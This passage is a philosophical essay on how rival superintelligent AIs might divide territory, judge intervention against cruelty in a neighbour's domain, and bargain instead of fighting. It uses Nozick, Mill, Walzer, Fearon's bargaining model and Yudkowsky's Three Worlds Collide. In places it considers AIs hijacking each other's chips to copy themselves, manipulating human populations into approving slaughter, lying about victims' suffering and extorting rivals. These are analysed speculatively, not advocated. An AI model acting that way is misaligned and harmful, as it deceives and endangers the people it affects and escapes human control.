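If both AIs insist on their rights, A leaves the factory idle and B runs it. The result is b, although both prefer a. Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people in this position can waive their rights. Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* describes rights in Gibbard's system as alienable. A could give up its claim to c over a, because insisting on it only leads to b, which A likes least. Without that claim, the ranking is no longer circular and runs a, b, c.

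A contract could produce this result, with A promising to run the factory and B promising not to. But if B keeps its promise, A would prefer to leave the factory idle, which is the worst outcome for B. To prevent this, B would need to monitor whether A runs the factory and be able to force it to, although A's right was supposed to keep B out of that decision. The waiver works well between people who keep their promises or live under a court, but rival superintelligences might not do either.

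Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights limit which options are available, rather than being part of the ranking, and that people choose among the options that remain. A's right lets it rule out option a by refusing to run the factory, and B's right then lets it choose b over c. Since nobody has to rank all three options, there is no circle. The outcome is still b, so both AIs do worse than they could have, but Nozick did not claim that respecting rights would satisfy as many preferences as possible. A and B are free to make a better deal if they can.

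According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, these rights hold even without a social contract and constrain groups and institutions as well as individuals. They would suit a world with no treaties, but a rival that recognises no moral rules would not recognise them either.

The economist Kotaro Suzumura credits Nozick's remark with inspiring accounts of rights that use game theory. Geist includes an example from this work in which two agents each choose white or blue. A wants to match B, while B wants to differ from A. The table shows how each agent ranks the outcomes.

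| | B chooses white | B chooses blue |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses white** | A's 1st, B's 3rd | A's 4th, B's 2nd |
| **A chooses blue** | A's 3rd, B's 1st | A's 2nd, B's 4th |

Neither knows what the other will do, and each avoids the choice that could bring its worst outcome, so A chooses blue and B chooses white. A would have preferred both to be white, an outcome that differs from the actual one only in A's own choice. If having a domain means that A's preference decides between two such outcomes, A's right has failed. But nobody stopped A from choosing white, so it seems more natural to say that A's domain gives it a free choice without guaranteeing the outcome. A treaty between AIs could likewise list what each may do on its own territory without guaranteeing either one the outcome it prefers.

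One could also ignore meddling preferences. If the shared preference for a over b doesn't count, the ranking in the factory case is b, c, a. But Geist points out that such a preference may come from concern about consequences rather than nosiness. The prude may worry about how the other man will behave after reading the book, and a superintelligence may have a much better reason to worry about what its rival builds in its own domain.

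The problem also arises for more refined ideas of freedom. Philip Pettit defends a republican account, on which people are unfree if someone has arbitrary power over them, even if that power is never used. An AI that survives only because a stronger rival happens to tolerate it would be unfree in this sense. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* argues that Pettit's account faces a version of Sen's paradox, and that restricting which preferences count does not easily avoid it. Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung showed the conflict can return even if each person describes and understands the same events differently, as rival superintelligences probably would. *The Distribution of Rights in Society* proposes several weaker notions of a right that are consistent with the Pareto principle, but concedes that they have deficiencies too.

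Nozick's account seems the most usable for agents without a government, because they can apply it without agreeing on how to rank outcomes, though they must still agree on who owns what.

### Who owns an empty galaxy

Locke thought that people come to own an unowned thing by mixing their labour with it, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Nozick asked whether a private astronaut who clears a plot on Mars would own the plot, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. In another of his examples, someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea seems to lose the juice rather than gain the sea. A superintelligence that landed a probe on one asteroid would have a similarly weak claim to the galaxy around it.

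Locke's proviso also becomes very restrictive once supply is limited. Suppose AIs can reach 100 star systems and claim them one at a time. Whoever takes the last one leaves none for others, so nobody may take it. But then whoever takes the 99th leaves only a system that nobody may take, so that claim fails too. The same reasoning rules out the 98th, and so on back to the first.

Nozick preferred a weaker proviso. A claimant may take something even if others can no longer claim it, as long as this leaves them no worse off than if it had stayed open for anyone to use. The claimant can compensate them to meet this condition. Say B could have used 40 systems if nobody owned any, but A claims 90 and leaves B only 10. If A also gives B technology that quadruples what B gets from each system, B ends up with the equivalent of 40 and has no complaint.

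This works if B wants to make as many paperclips as possible. But B may want nobody anywhere to make anything else. Every claim by A would then leave B worse off by B's own values, so a single preference about what others do could prevent all ownership. To avoid this, the proviso has to compare the resources B can use and ignore how satisfied B is with the rest of the universe. The same restriction applies to A, so A could not object that the paperclip makers harm it by wasting their galaxies.

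The proviso can also limit an owner's rights after the property is acquired. Nozick thought that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes, and that someone who already owns one may not do so if all the others dry up. The same could be true of the heavy elements in the suffering case. A neighbour may normally refuse to sell what it owns, but if it controlled the only remaining supply, refusing to sell any could exceed its property rights.

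If agents leave the question to a race, as Carlsmith's comparison with settlers suggests, the fastest will get most of the universe. In his talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith considered whether agents that value beauty or the prevention of suffering might lose to "locusts", which care only about growth and power. One commenter guessed that leaving locusts entirely alone would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. He finds it hard to see how to prevent such a future without a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong advantage for defenders. Superintelligences could try to avoid the race by dividing the galaxies beforehand, though one that expected to win would want a large share.

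### Shadows and new minds

Even when boundaries are settled, what one agent does within its own domain affects its neighbours. A commenter called tailcalled made this point under Carlsmith's essay with the example of dense housing. Tall buildings block their neighbours' sunlight, but tailcalled thought that objecting to them for this reason does more harm than good. Some such effects have to be allowed, or hardly anyone could build anything, but allowing all of them would let an agent ruin its neighbour without entering its territory.

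The suffering community's solar panels fall between these extremes. A neighbour might build solar collectors on its own orbit, for its own use, and happen to shade the panels. It might also put up a screen only to cut off the community's power. The shadow is the same, so a rule based only on physical effects can't distinguish the two cases, while one based on purpose can but gives the neighbour a reason to find some other use for the screen. In tailcalled's view, rules that block particular acts generally have this problem, because agents look for the nearest act that the rule does not block. An AI charged with protecting boundaries would also give anyone who wanted its help an incentive to describe whatever they disliked as a boundary violation.

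An AI might not own the new minds it makes, even if it runs them on its own hardware. Labour normally gives people a claim to what they make, but few would say that parents own their children, and a digital mind may have interests just as a child does. Carlsmith held that people may not abuse digital minds in their own back yards any more than they may abuse their children there.

If new minds also get domains of their own, an agent could multiply its claims. Suppose A and B agree to divide 100 star systems equally among all minds. If A then makes 98 copies of itself, A and its copies get 99 systems and B gets one. tailcalled warned similarly that someone could mass-produce the simplest entity whose boundaries others must respect. Dividing the systems only between A and B, as the founding parties, would prevent this, but later minds would get nothing, even those with interests and goals of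 their own.

It is also unclear which minds should qualify. Carlsmith was unusually open to tolerating AIs that are not conscious. He imagined aliens who denied humans consideration because human introspection lacked some design detail the aliens cared about. He tentatively suggested looking instead at agency, cognitive sophistication and whether the mind would have been a good partner for cooperation in other circumstances. A superintelligent paperclip maker might meet this standard even if it were not conscious.

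A maker can also choose what its creations want. In *On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith discusses C. S. Lewis's fear that people who master human nature, and no longer believe in an objective morality, will shape later generations as a poultry-keeper shapes young birds, for purposes the birds know nothing about. An AI could similarly fill its domain with contented servants, like the digital minds in Forethought's example.

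### Borders that nobody can hold

Steven Byrnes, in another comment on Carlsmith's essay, raised the possibility that boundaries can be enforced only while technology is immature. Tiny self-copying machines that ignore borders may be much easier to build than machines that respect borders, or defences that keep the intruders out. AIs could also take over each other's chips, by hacking or with a robot, and use them to run more copies of themselves. Byrnes was explaining why some people doubt a future of respected boundaries, and said he had no strong position himself.

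The physics of space might favour defenders instead. The commenter who put the loss from locusts at 20% thought serious precautions would be necessary unless defenders were known to have the advantage.

In Carlsmith's description of Yudkowsky's view, only hard power and ethics make agents respect a boundary. Rivals without a shared ethics can rely only on power. If attack becomes much easier than defence, each AI therefore controls only what its neighbours have not yet chosen to take, as in Hobbes's state of nature. A liberal superintelligence would still have its own moral reason to stay out of a domain it could easily enter, but its defenceless neighbour would have to judge whether that superintelligence is really liberal and will remain so.

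## Intervening to stop cruelty inside a rival's domain

A liberal superintelligence stays out of its neighbour's domain because what happens there is the neighbour's own business, but this reason covers only what the neighbour does with its own life and belongings. In *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual*, a chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill claimed perfect freedom for conduct that affects only the interests of the person who chooses it. A slaughter line affects the interests of everyone on it. If they are moral patients, the AI running the line is deciding what happens to other beings' lives and cannot claim that the matter concerns only itself.

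The cruelty that Carlsmith accepts as grounds for crossing a border often violates a second border inside the first, as child abuse and genocide do. On this view, a rescuer still accepts the idea of a domain but holds that the victim has one too, which includes at least the victim's own body.

The argument for intervening holds only if four conditions are met. The victims must be able to feel, because processing machinery that feels nothing gives nobody a reason to interfere. They must not have validly consented. The intervention must be likely to stop the cruelty, and the harm it does must be proportionate to the harm it prevents.

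The last two conditions can fail even when the cruelty is extreme. In an invented example, the lines will kill 1,000 victims a day for another year, or 365,000 in total. A strike would kill 50,000 bystanders and has a 40% chance of stopping the lines for good, so it would save 0.4 × 365,000 = 146,000 victims in expectation, more than the number of bystanders killed. But if the AI would respond to a failed strike by doubling its rate of killing, the strike would also add 0.6 × 365,000 = 219,000 expected deaths and do far more harm than good. It would need about a 57% chance of success to break even.

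Counting deaths also leaves out most of what is wrong with torture. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated conditions such as dependence on a feeding tube as worse than death. They also explain that a classical utilitarian could accept a great deal of suffering in exchange for even more happiness, while others believe that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Two interveners who agreed on all the facts could therefore disagree about whether a strike was proportionate.

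### Rescue across the borders of states

In "A Few Words on Non-Intervention" (1859), Mill thought other states should generally not free a people from its own government, because people who have not fought for their freedom will not keep it. He made an exception where a foreign power keeps the tyrant in power, since intervening then only offsets that foreign help. He also allowed neighbours to end a civil war that neither side could win.

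Mill's main argument does not work for the suffering community. Captives on an assembly line cannot revolt, and neither can digital minds whose maker can delete them, so we cannot tell from their failure to free themselves whether they want to be free. Mill also denied "barbarous" peoples the protection of the rule because he thought they would not follow it in return, and he used this to defend British conduct in India. A superintelligence could easily take the same view of any mind less capable than itself.

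In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political theorist Michael Walzer kept the presumption against intervention but revised Mill's exceptions and added one that allows outsiders to stop enslavement and massacre. His best example was India's invasion of East Pakistan in 1971, which ended the Pakistani army's killing of Bengalis. India had its own strategic reasons, but Walzer thought they mattered less than the fact that it did what a rescuer would do and left soon afterwards. Judging an intervention by the intervener's conduct is also useful when the intervener is a superintelligence, because outsiders may be unable to inspect its motives.

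John Rawls considered a case very similar to the suffering case in a footnote to *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He imagined a developed society resembling the Aztecs that threatens no law-abiding neighbour but enslaves its lower class and keeps the younger slaves for human sacrifice. Rawls called states that refuse to comply with a reasonable law of peoples "outlaw states". He would first make this society realise that it cannot join in cooperation with others while it violates human rights, and would allow force if the offences were egregious and sanctions failed. Exclusion puts pressure on this society because it wants to trade, but a self-sufficient AI would lose very little by being excluded.

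The best-known list of criteria comes from *The Responsibility to Protect*, the 2001 report of an international commission that the Canadian government set up. In 2005 United Nations members endorsed a narrower doctrine, which covers genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

| Criterion | What the commission asked for | Use between superintelligences |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | Large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing, under way or imminent | Usable, though rivals may disagree about who counts as a victim |
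| Right intention | The main purpose is to end the suffering | Usable as a check on oneself, while others can judge only by conduct |
| Last resort | Milder means have failed or clearly would fail | Usable |
| Proportional means | No more force than the rescue needs | Usable, if the intervener can compare the harms |
| Reasonable prospects | The rescue will probably work and not make things worse | Usable |
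| Right authority | Approval, preferably from the UN Security Council | Presupposes shared law |

An agent can apply the first five criteria alone, but the sixth requires an institution that the target has some reason to recognise. The commission also argued that sovereignty includes a duty to protect one's own people, and that states accept this duty when they join the United Nations. The suffering AI has not joined any institution through which it would have accepted such a duty.

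Without the sixth criterion, the intervener is the judge in its own case. It could partly make up for this by asking several agents with different values whether they would also intervene. Sotala and Gloor argue that nearly all plausible value systems want to avoid suffering on an astronomical scale, so agents who agree on little else might agree here. Their agreement would not bind the AI causing the suffering, and it would count for less if they had all learned their values from the same text.

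### Three Worlds Collide

Eliezer Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) examines a rescue in which the two sides share no law. A human starship meets aliens who each have a hundred or more children and eat nearly all of them. In the first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the crew learn that the children have full-sized brains, can talk, and protest while their parents eat them. The crew later discover that a child's brain survives in the parent's stomach for about a month, probably in great pain. Scarcity once made this winnowing necessary. The aliens could now choose to have only one child each, but they regard the winnowing as the centre of morality, and their word for "good" means eating children.

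The Babyeaters, as the human crew call them, are peaceful toward strangers and leave their ship's shields down. The crew can't find a good remedy. An army could rescue the children, but they would grow up wanting to eat their own children. The crew consider exterminating the species or imprisoning it forever. They also consider altering its genes so that each parent has only one child, which would leave the adults loathing themselves. The officer responsible for the crew's sanity won't let his colleagues declare a crusade until they can say what they would change the Babyeaters into.

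A third and far more advanced species, the Superhappies, then arrives. They have abolished suffering among themselves and feel the pain of others, so they find human life intolerable. When the captain objects that humans chose to keep pain, the Superhappies' envoy replies that this choice matters less in her species' values than in his. She adds that human children have made no such choice and only want the pain to stop. The crew had made almost the same argument about the Babyeaters' children.

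The envoy proposes that all three species change. Humans and Babyeaters would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble. The Babyeaters would eat their young only before they became self-aware. To compensate the Babyeaters, the other two species would start producing extra babies and eating them at that stage. The Superhappies would acquire a sense of humour and learn to enjoy more complicated pleasures. The captain admits that humans had not even considered compensating the Babyeaters. When the Babyeaters do not agree, the Superhappies destroy their ship.

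The Superhappies can claim to meet all four conditions. Human children suffer without having agreed to it, the cure works, and the Superhappies think it does little harm. Anyone who would rescue the Babyeaters' children therefore has to accept the cure for humanity or explain how the cases differ.

One difference is that the argument for protecting children doesn't cover adults. It might justify numbing a child's broken finger, but an adult who wants to remain capable of embarrassment is nobody's victim, so the envoy's demand that adults change too is a meddling preference. Another difference is severity. Walzer's threshold for intervention is enslavement or massacre, which covers children being digested alive for a month but not heartbreak. The Superhappies could ask why the threshold belongs there, since any pain may look like an atrocity to a species that has none. But humans have a reason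 to accept a high threshold when they deal with weaker species, because they may meet a stronger one that is more easily appalled.

Human children later approve of how they grew up, and adult Babyeaters also approve of the winnowing. But nearly all human children live to give an opinion. If only one Babyeater child in a hundred survives, a poll of adults leaves out 99% of the children who went through the winnowing.

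Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the first, humanity accepts the change, but beforehand many people kill themselves and many parents kill their children. In the second, which he called the true ending, the officer stuns the captain and the crew destroy a star to cut the Superhappies off from Earth. This kills most of the fifteen billion people living around it, but leaves the Superhappies' route to the Babyeaters open. According to the fan wiki page *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* on All The Tropes, one of the most common reactions is that the first ending is better.

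Those readers may be right, but the suicides show how an intervener can misjudge whether its actions are proportionate. The Superhappies saw almost no value in what they were removing, although many humans would rather die than lose it, and human officials hid the deaths from the Superhappies. An AI that wants to rescue a community would likewise need to know what its members care about, which the members have a reason to hide.

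### Approval produced by the accused

The suffering community's members approve of the slaughter, but nobody can consent on behalf of somebody else. Their approval matters only if they volunteer to be slaughtered themselves, and not if the victims are prisoners, animals or digital minds.

The inhabitants' approval is also poor evidence that the arrangement is good for them. An AI that can persuade 99% of a population to support slaughter could presumably persuade as many to oppose it, so a poll would mostly reflect what the AI wanted.

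Consent can be valid even when the choice is bad, because people are entitled to make their own mistakes, but the choice has to be theirs. A surgeon who hypnotised a patient into agreeing to an operation would not have the patient's consent. It is hard to say which influences void consent, though, because parents, teachers and friends shape everyone's values. If influence by a more skilful persuader voided it, even people who grew up with a kindly AI could not consent to anything.

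It seems better to look at how the persuader works, and whether it hides facts, blocks other voices, or exploits people's weaknesses in ways they would resent if they understood. In the same chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill discussed the Mormons of Utah. He disliked their polygamy, but thought no community had a right to force another to be civilised, provided the other attacked nobody and let dissatisfied members leave. The suffering community's closed network suggests that it would fail such a test, although freedom to leave would prove little if the AI could persuade everyone to stay.

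A more demanding test would be to give volunteers some months away from the AI, with access to opposing arguments, and then ask them again. The neighbour's AI would have to keep quiet too, or it would only replace one influence with another. If the volunteers still wanted to go to the lines, their consent would be much harder to dismiss.

Volunteers would also need to be free to change their minds. Mill held that freedom does not include selling oneself into slavery, because the sale ends the freedom that was supposed to justify it. A volunteer who begs for release no longer consents, and becomes a victim if the line keeps running. Since the AI wants as much suffering as possible, and people in agony generally want it to stop, most volunteers would presumably withdraw their consent.

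The same doubts apply to a rescuer. In the first ending of *Three Worlds Collide*, the captain expects the changed humans to regret that so many died to avoid the change, just as they will regret not eating infants. Their gratitude would not show that the Superhappies had been right, and if a neighbouring AI converted the suffering community, its members' thanks would not show that the AI had been right either.

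### Knowing who suffers

An outsider usually judges suffering by behaviour. The Babyeaters' children scream and run away, and since they evolved with brains that can learn and talk, the crew have good reason to believe they are suffering. The Superhappies' proposal would make this evidence unreliable. The young would no longer be self-aware, but they would still flee, scream and make simple objections by instinct, so the hunt would look the same to an observer.

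A digital mind's screams may be weak evidence that it can suffer, because its maker can build it to scream either way. Suppose an observer thinks a digital mind is 50% likely to be capable of suffering. Minds that can suffer have a 99% chance of screaming, but their maker has also built 90% of the minds that can't suffer to scream. Hearing the mind scream raises the probability that it can suffer to 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.45), or about 52%. The observer would learn far more by examining how the mind works, but it would need access to do that.

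An AI that wants to cause suffering probably knows a good deal about its victims, but it has reasons to lie. If it fears an attack, it may claim that they feel nothing, and if it hopes to be offered something to stop, it may claim that they are in agony. Its use of energy may be more informative than its claims. If it wants real suffering, it would not waste scarce energy on minds it believed felt nothing, unless it was running them as decoys.

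Carlsmith recommends erring on the side of caution when deciding which minds deserve moral concern. Caution about the victims favours inspection and measures the intervener can reverse. It does not automatically favour force, because the AI and its human members may be moral patients too.

Large numbers of potential victims can also distort the decision. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. Even at a 1% chance that such minds can suffer, the expected number of victims is 10^23, and almost any war would look proportionate. A superintelligence that wanted to provoke a war could then do so by claiming, without verification, to be running that many minds.

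### Up the ladder

Open persuasion easily meets the conditions, but it can still do harm. The crew's expert on the Babyeaters warns that if humans convinced them they had done wrong, they would exterminate themselves, because they have no concept of forgiveness. Members of the suffering community might react similarly when they realised what they had cheered for, so an honest appeal should include a way for them to go on living. An AI that claims the right to argue with its neighbours also has little reason to object when they argue back. The Babyeaters, for instance, send the humans a carefully composed argument for eating children, and the crew agree that someone ought to read it.

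Breaking into the closed network is harder to justify, although the AI closed it partly to keep members from hearing outside information. A message with facts and an offer of refuge would give them a choice they lacked, unless the intervening superintelligence used its full persuasive skill to sway them.

An embargo on heavy elements stops the supplier from contributing to the slaughter. But sanctions normally work because a government does not want its people to suffer, or fears what they will do if they suffer too much. The suffering AI wants suffering inside its territory, so it gains something if an embargo leaves its members hungry. Only an embargo on things that the lines need and the members don't would probably help.

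Shading the solar panels has the same drawback for human members, who would freeze. Digital victims might stop running when the power failed, which would end their agony without causing more, but could also amount to killing them if nobody could restart them. The case for a blockade therefore depends partly on whether the victims are human or digital, and on whether the AI would cut power to the lines or to the heating first.

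Sabotage can target the lines alone, so it comes closest to a pure rescue. The AI can rebuild, so sabotage may only stop the lines for a while, but rescuers could use that time to evacuate the victims. If they cannot evacuate anyone, they have to consider whether the AI will make up for the interruption by running the new lines harder.

Destroying the AI would stop it from running the slaughter lines and persuading its members to approve of slaughter. But the members would still approve, and could restart the lines by hand. They might also depend on the AI for food and medicine. Disconnecting the AI from the lines would be better than destroying it, if the intervener could do that.

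Takeover is the surest way to stop the killing, but it is also the hardest intervention to end. India could leave East Pakistan because the Bengalis wanted to govern themselves and had no wish to continue the massacre. If a neighbour took over the suffering community and then left, it would return power to people who wanted the lines back. It would have to stay or change their minds, and a population that agrees with its occupier after years of skilled persuasion is in much the same position as before. A limited takeover could protect the victims without converting everyone to the intervener's values, by controlling the lines and the exits and leaving the rest of the community's life alone.

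### Suffering as leverage

An AI that is known to care about suffering gives others a way to extort it. Suppose A would give up 10 units of energy to prevent a certain amount of suffering. Another AI, C, has no interest in suffering but could cause that amount by using 1 unit. If C demands 6 units and A hands them over, C gains 6 without using any of its own, and has a reason to threaten A again. If A never gives in and C knows this, carrying out the threat would use up 1 unit and gain C nothing, so C has no reason to make it. But C may not believe that A will refuse, or may carry out the threat anyway to intimidate its next target, and victims would then suffer because of A's policy.

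Unlike C, the suffering AI would run its lines even if nobody cared. If A pays it to run fewer, A gets a real reduction in suffering and is not giving in to a threat. A could try to pay only for reductions below the number of lines its rival would have run if nobody could be extorted, but A cannot easily observe that number. The suffering AI could build extra lines before the negotiations and claim that it had always planned them. C could even build a successor that really wants suffering, then charge A for restraining it.

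Victims can also serve as hostages against a rescue. If the AI causing the suffering promises to torment two new victims for each one that A frees, the threat deters A only because A cares about the victims. The humans in *Three Worlds Collide* could have made a similar threat. Destroying the star where the three species met would have put the Babyeaters' children beyond the Superhappies' reach, so the humans could have demanded that the Superhappies leave humanity unchanged in return for sparing the star. The crew discuss destroying it only as a means of escape, and are horrified when the captain reminds them of the children.

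Tobias Baumann, who works on reducing future suffering, has proposed giving an AI a surrogate goal. A would be designed to dislike something harmless, such as metal spheres of a particular size, and to respond to threats to make them exactly as it would have responded to threats of suffering. C could then threaten to make spheres, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody. This works only if C believes that A's aversion to spheres is real. A surrogate goal would not help against the suffering AI, which has its own reason to prefer real victims.

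### Where there are no victims

The case for rescue does not apply to the paperclip dispute if nobody in the factory is suffering or held against their will, because a neighbour who wants to close the factory then has only a preference about how a rival runs its own domain.

A classical utilitarian might still see a great loss. As Sotala and Gloor explain, classical utilitarianism can treat 10^20 happy lives as being as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad. Filling a galaxy with paperclips when it could have held 10^20 happy people would then be as large a loss as filling an otherwise empty galaxy with 10^20 miserable ones. But people who never exist cannot be rescued, and many moral views hold that never being created is not bad for anyone. The utilitarian would therefore need a different argument for intervention.

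But if the factory turned out to run on digital minds in pain, a neighbour could intervene for their sake, though only as far as necessary to free them. The owner could go on making paperclips if it replaced the minds with machinery that felt nothing.

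## Why rivals with opposed values may still prefer a settlement

An AI that objects to a rival's factory running on digital minds in pain could offer the rival something to switch to machinery, instead of raiding the factory. If switching takes few resources, both may do better than they would by fighting. The prisoner's dilemma leaves this possibility out, because each AI can only hold back or intervene. An AI that cares about suffering might prefer open conflict to leaving a rival's slaughter lines alone, but prefer a deal that closes half of them to either of those outcomes.

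The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), asked why such deals ever fail. War is destructive, so two sides could in principle agree in advance to whatever outcome it would produce and avoid the losses of fighting. One common explanation, much like Hobbes's, is that no higher authority stops them from fighting. Fearon thought this explains why states can fight, but not why they would choose such a destructive way to settle a dispute. It also doesn't explain war to say that each side expects to gain more from it than it loses, because both might gain even more from a bargain.

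### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B both want a group of star systems worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Each side also loses c by fighting, whether or not it wins. A therefore expects p − c from fighting, and B expects 1 − p − c.

If they divide the systems peacefully, A gets a share x and B gets 1 − x. A prefers this to war if x is more than p − c. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − c, so x must be less than p + c. Both therefore prefer a settlement to war if x is between p − c and p + c, which is called the bargaining range.

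With p = 0.6 and c = 0.1, A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3. These add up to 0.8, so a peaceful division leaves another 0.2 to share, and both sides prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. If A were stronger, with p = 0.8, that range would be 0.7 to 0.9. A would get more, but both would still have a reason to settle.

Fearon made three assumptions. Both sides know there is a true probability that A would win. Neither side likes gambling, so each values half the prize at least as much as an even chance of getting all of it. The sides can divide the prize as finely as they like.

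The second assumption might be false for some AIs. If each AI has a project that needs most of the star systems, the value of a share might be its square, so that half the systems are worth only a quarter as much as all of them. With the same p and c, A would then need a share of more than 0.71 and B more than 0.55, which is impossible because together they exceed the whole. If instead the first few systems matter most and the value of a share is its square root, A would accept anything over 0.25 and B anything over 0.09. An AI that mainly wants a secure home is therefore much easier to settle with than one that wants everything.

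### When each side hates what the other would do

So far, A and B care only about their own shares. But rival superintelligences may each care at least as much about what the other does with its share. The following extension of the model is an original calculation, not Fearon's. It assumes that the two are equally hostile, agree on p, value every part of the prize equally and divide all of it between them.

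Suppose each side counts the other's share as a loss with weight k. A peaceful division that gives A a share x is then worth x − k(1 − x) to A. Winning a war is worth 1 to A and losing it is worth −k, so if A wins with probability p and each side loses c by fighting, A expects p − k(1 − p) − c from war. A prefers to settle if (1 + k)x is more than (1 + k)p − c, so the smallest share it will accept is p − c/(1 + k). By the same steps, the largest share B will concede to A is p + c/(1 + k).

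| What each side counts, with p = 0.6 and c = 0.1 | Range for A's share | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Its own share and war costs | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Also the other's share, as an equal loss (k = 1) | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Also the other's share, as a ninefold loss (k = 9) | 0.59 to 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Also the other's war costs, as an equal gain | 0.60 only | 0 |

Hostility narrows the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war because it raises the stakes. The difference between winning and losing grows from 1 to 1 + k, while the losses from fighting stay the same. Fearon pointed out that c measures these losses relative to what a side could gain by winning, so raising the stakes has the same effect as making war less destructive.

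In the last row of the table, each side counts the other's war costs as a gain, with the same weight as its own costs. The two cancel out, so war costs neither side anything overall. The only division both would accept is 0.6, and they are indifferent between that and fighting. If they gave each other's costs any more weight, no division would satisfy both. This is consistent with Fearon's argument, because he made an exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake.

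An AI could count its rival's losses as a gain without being spiteful. A war might destroy factories that B would have used for things A hates. If A and B also apply the weight of 9 to each other's losses, A will not accept less than 0.68, and B will not let A have more than 0.52.

The hostility may also be one-sided, as it could be in the suffering case. Suppose A applies the weight of 9 to everything B has or loses, while B cares only about its own share and costs. A still demands a share of at least 0.68, but B will now let A have up to 0.70. They can still settle because B can give A what it would otherwise lose in the war, and A likes receiving this at least as much as seeing it destroyed. One-sided hostility can therefore make a settlement very unfavourable to its target without ruling it out.

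### Gains from wanting different things

Opposed values can also give rivals more to trade. Suppose A values all the available energy at 9 points and all the metal at 1, while B values the energy at 1 and the metal at 9. If they split both equally, each gets 5 points. If A takes the energy and B takes the metal, each gets 9. If they fight over everything with even odds and each loses 1 point in the war, each can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 points. A and B can therefore gain up to 10 points in total by settling instead of fighting, while two AIs that both had A's preferences could gain at most 2.

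Agents with similar tastes can be worse rivals than agents with different ones if each wants the same thing for itself. Two AIs with exactly the same goal for the whole world would have nothing to fight about. Agents with different goals may still compete, because, as Bostrom points out, nearly any goal gives an agent reason to want energy and matter. If two AIs need the same resources for different projects, they have less to trade.

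Rival AIs with opposed values could still trade changes in how they use their resources. Suppose one runs a paperclip factory in a way that causes suffering, which its neighbour wants to prevent. The owner might lose 1 unit by switching to machinery, while the neighbour might value the switch at 50, so any transfer between those amounts would leave both better off. This trade would not work with an AI that wants the suffering itself.

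Strong mutual hostility makes another kind of deal possible, in which both sides leave part of the prize unused. With k = 9, if A and B each leave 0.1 of the prize unused, each loses 0.1 of its own and gains 0.9 because its rival has less. By these numbers, both would rather leave all the star systems empty than divide them at 0.6 or fight over them. Each would have to verify that the other was really leaving its systems alone.

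### Secrets and bluffs

If a bargaining range nearly always exists, something must prevent the sides from finding it or agreeing on a point inside it. Fearon's first explanation is private information. In his example, two states bargain over $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and that each has a 50% chance of winning. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. But if each is certain it would win, each expects $80 from war, and they cannot both get that much from $100.

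Hostility makes such disagreements more dangerous. In the calculation above, two sides that care only about themselves can disagree about A's chance of winning by up to 0.2 and still have a range. With k = 9, the range disappears if A puts its chance at 0.62 and B puts it at 0.59.

Fearon argued that fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win a fight. If they disagree, at least one of them must know something the other does not, and both could gain by sharing it. They often don't share it, because each also wants a good deal and can get one by exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight.

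To see how this leads to war, suppose A makes a single demand, which B can accept or fight. As before, p is 0.6 and war costs A 0.1, but A doesn't know B's cost. A thinks there is an 80% chance that B's cost is 0.1, in which case B will accept a demand of 0.7. Otherwise B's cost is 0.02, and it will accept no more than 0.62. A is sure to get 0.62 if it demands that much. If it demands 0.7, it can expect 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66. A therefore does better with the higher demand, although this carries a 20% risk of a war both sides would rather avoid. B could say its cost is low, but it would say this either way, so A learns nothing.

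According to Fearon, this is roughly what happened in July 1914. Russia warned that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia, and German leaders dismissed the warnings because they expected Russia to bluster. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe its claims about the quality of its army, and explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan.

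Actions such as mobilising troops are more convincing than words because a state unwilling to fight might not risk them. But they are convincing partly because they make war more likely.

Superintelligent rivals would probably avoid some of these problems. They should not be misled by patriotic overconfidence, and they would be less likely to draw different conclusions from the same evidence. However, they might still keep secrets from each other. A superintelligence may be far better than a general at working out what its rival can do, but the rival will also be far better at hiding it. Each would still have the same reasons as Japan to conceal a plan of attack.

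Better information does not always prevent war either. Powell (2006) observed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that in standard models of this kind, a side that knows exactly what its rival wants will always prefer to concede it rather than fight. In the 1930s, however, Britain made concessions while it was unsure of Hitler's aims and became less willing to satisfy him as they became clear. Private information also explains long wars poorly, since the sides usually learn a lot about each other within a few years. Powell cites figures that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years.

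The start of a particular war may also have no full explanation. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a single war to explaining why a coin came up heads. If so, even an excellent theory of conflict between superintelligences could give only the probability of war.

### Prizes that two sides cannot share

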